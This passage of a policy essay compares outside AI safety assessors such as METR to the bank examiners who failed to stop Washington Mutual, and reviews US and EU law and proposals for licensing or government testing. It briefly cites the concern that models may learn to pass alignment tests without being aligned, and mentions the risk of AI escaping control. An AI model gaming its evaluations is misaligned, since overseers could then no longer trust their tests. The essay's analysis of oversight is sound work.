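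Examiners saw serious problems at Washington Mutual (WaMu) but did not stop them. The bank's collapse in September 2008 remains the largest bank failure in US history. Examiners at its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), had criticised its lending for years, including loans for which WaMu took the borrower's word about income. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners had identified between 2004 and 2008.

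The inspectors general of the US Treasury and of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reviewed the failure of Washington Mutual (WaMu) in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). They found that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had rated the bank as fundamentally sound until early 2008 and had largely relied on its managers to track whether they had fixed the problems examiners found. Examiners said it would have been difficult to lower the rating while WaMu was making money and borrowers were repaying their loans. WaMu also supplied up to 15% of the OTS's fee income.

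The FDIC, which insured WaMu's deposits, wanted more access to the bank. Under an agreement between the agencies, it first had to show that WaMu posed a heightened risk, but it needed the access to find out whether WaMu did. Apollo could face a similar problem at OpenAI if it has to justify a wider scope with evidence it could get only under a wider scope.

METR does not depend on fees from Anthropic, and it has published its criticisms, which bank examiners were not free to do. US law keeps examination reports confidential, so WaMu's depositors and investors could not read the examiners' criticisms. But METR has none of the examiners' legal powers. The comparison is fair as a description of where METR's staff sit, but it overstates METR's power if it suggests that they can order Anthropic to do anything.

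The examiners' record also suggests that giving assessors legal powers would not be enough. The OTS had such powers but barely used them because the bank was profitable and nothing terrible had happened yet. The safety case of every leading AI lab is in a similar position today because nothing terrible has happened yet, although some of the labs are not profitable.

### What the law already requires

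California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to disclose how much those assessors were involved in evaluating each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so. The legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

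New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office for AI in the state's financial regulator. It doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor either.

The European Union has gone further with its code of practice. Developers that sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce serious risks.

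Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, so a test that METR develops could one day carry legal weight in Europe that it lacks in California.

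### Proposals to give assessors more force

One proposal is an industry standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA and fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of its rules and hears appeals.

Under such a system, an AI lab could not drop an inspector it disliked. The body could also pay salaries closer to the industry's and update its tests faster than Congress can pass laws. Like the nuclear companies, the labs have some interest in keeping one another careful.

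But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so no single one can easily pressure it. A similar body for half a dozen AI labs might depend on each for a large part of its budget. The labs could also write rules that suited them and burdened smaller competitors. An agreement among rivals to delay their products might breach antitrust law unless Congress allowed it. FINRA itself has made serious mistakes. A committee it set up in 2009 found that its staff had missed several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud.

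FINRA's force comes from compulsory membership and from the SEC behind it. A voluntary body for AI labs would have neither.

Licensing would apply to the assessors instead of the labs. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect audit firms, and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar ban for AI assessors would make Accenture's position hard to defend. Assessors who could lose their licence over a lenient report would also have a good reason to be strict.

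It is hard to know what a licence should certify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. If she is right, a licensing scheme introduced now could lock in tests that don't work, giving government approval to means-ends decoupling.

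Licensing also doesn't settle who picks the assessor. If labs can choose among licensed firms, they may go to the most lenient one. A regulator could assign the firms instead, though this would add some friction and the firms' skills might suit the labs less well. Rules on conflicts of interest don't need settled science, so a government could start with those and leave the tests for later.

A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the assessing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. They could not release a system without complying.

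No lab could dismiss such an assessor, and the assessor's staff could use classified knowledge to test for weapons risks. Opponents can reply that a single agency might be slow, take political orders or, as critics said of the administration's restrictions on models in 2026, act without consistent rules. The bill bars developers that refuse to take part from releasing their models, but Congress would have to pass another law to block the release of a model that does badly.

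Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for its proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Those three topics cover most of the questions to ask about an outside check, but not what a lab would have to do after a bad finding.
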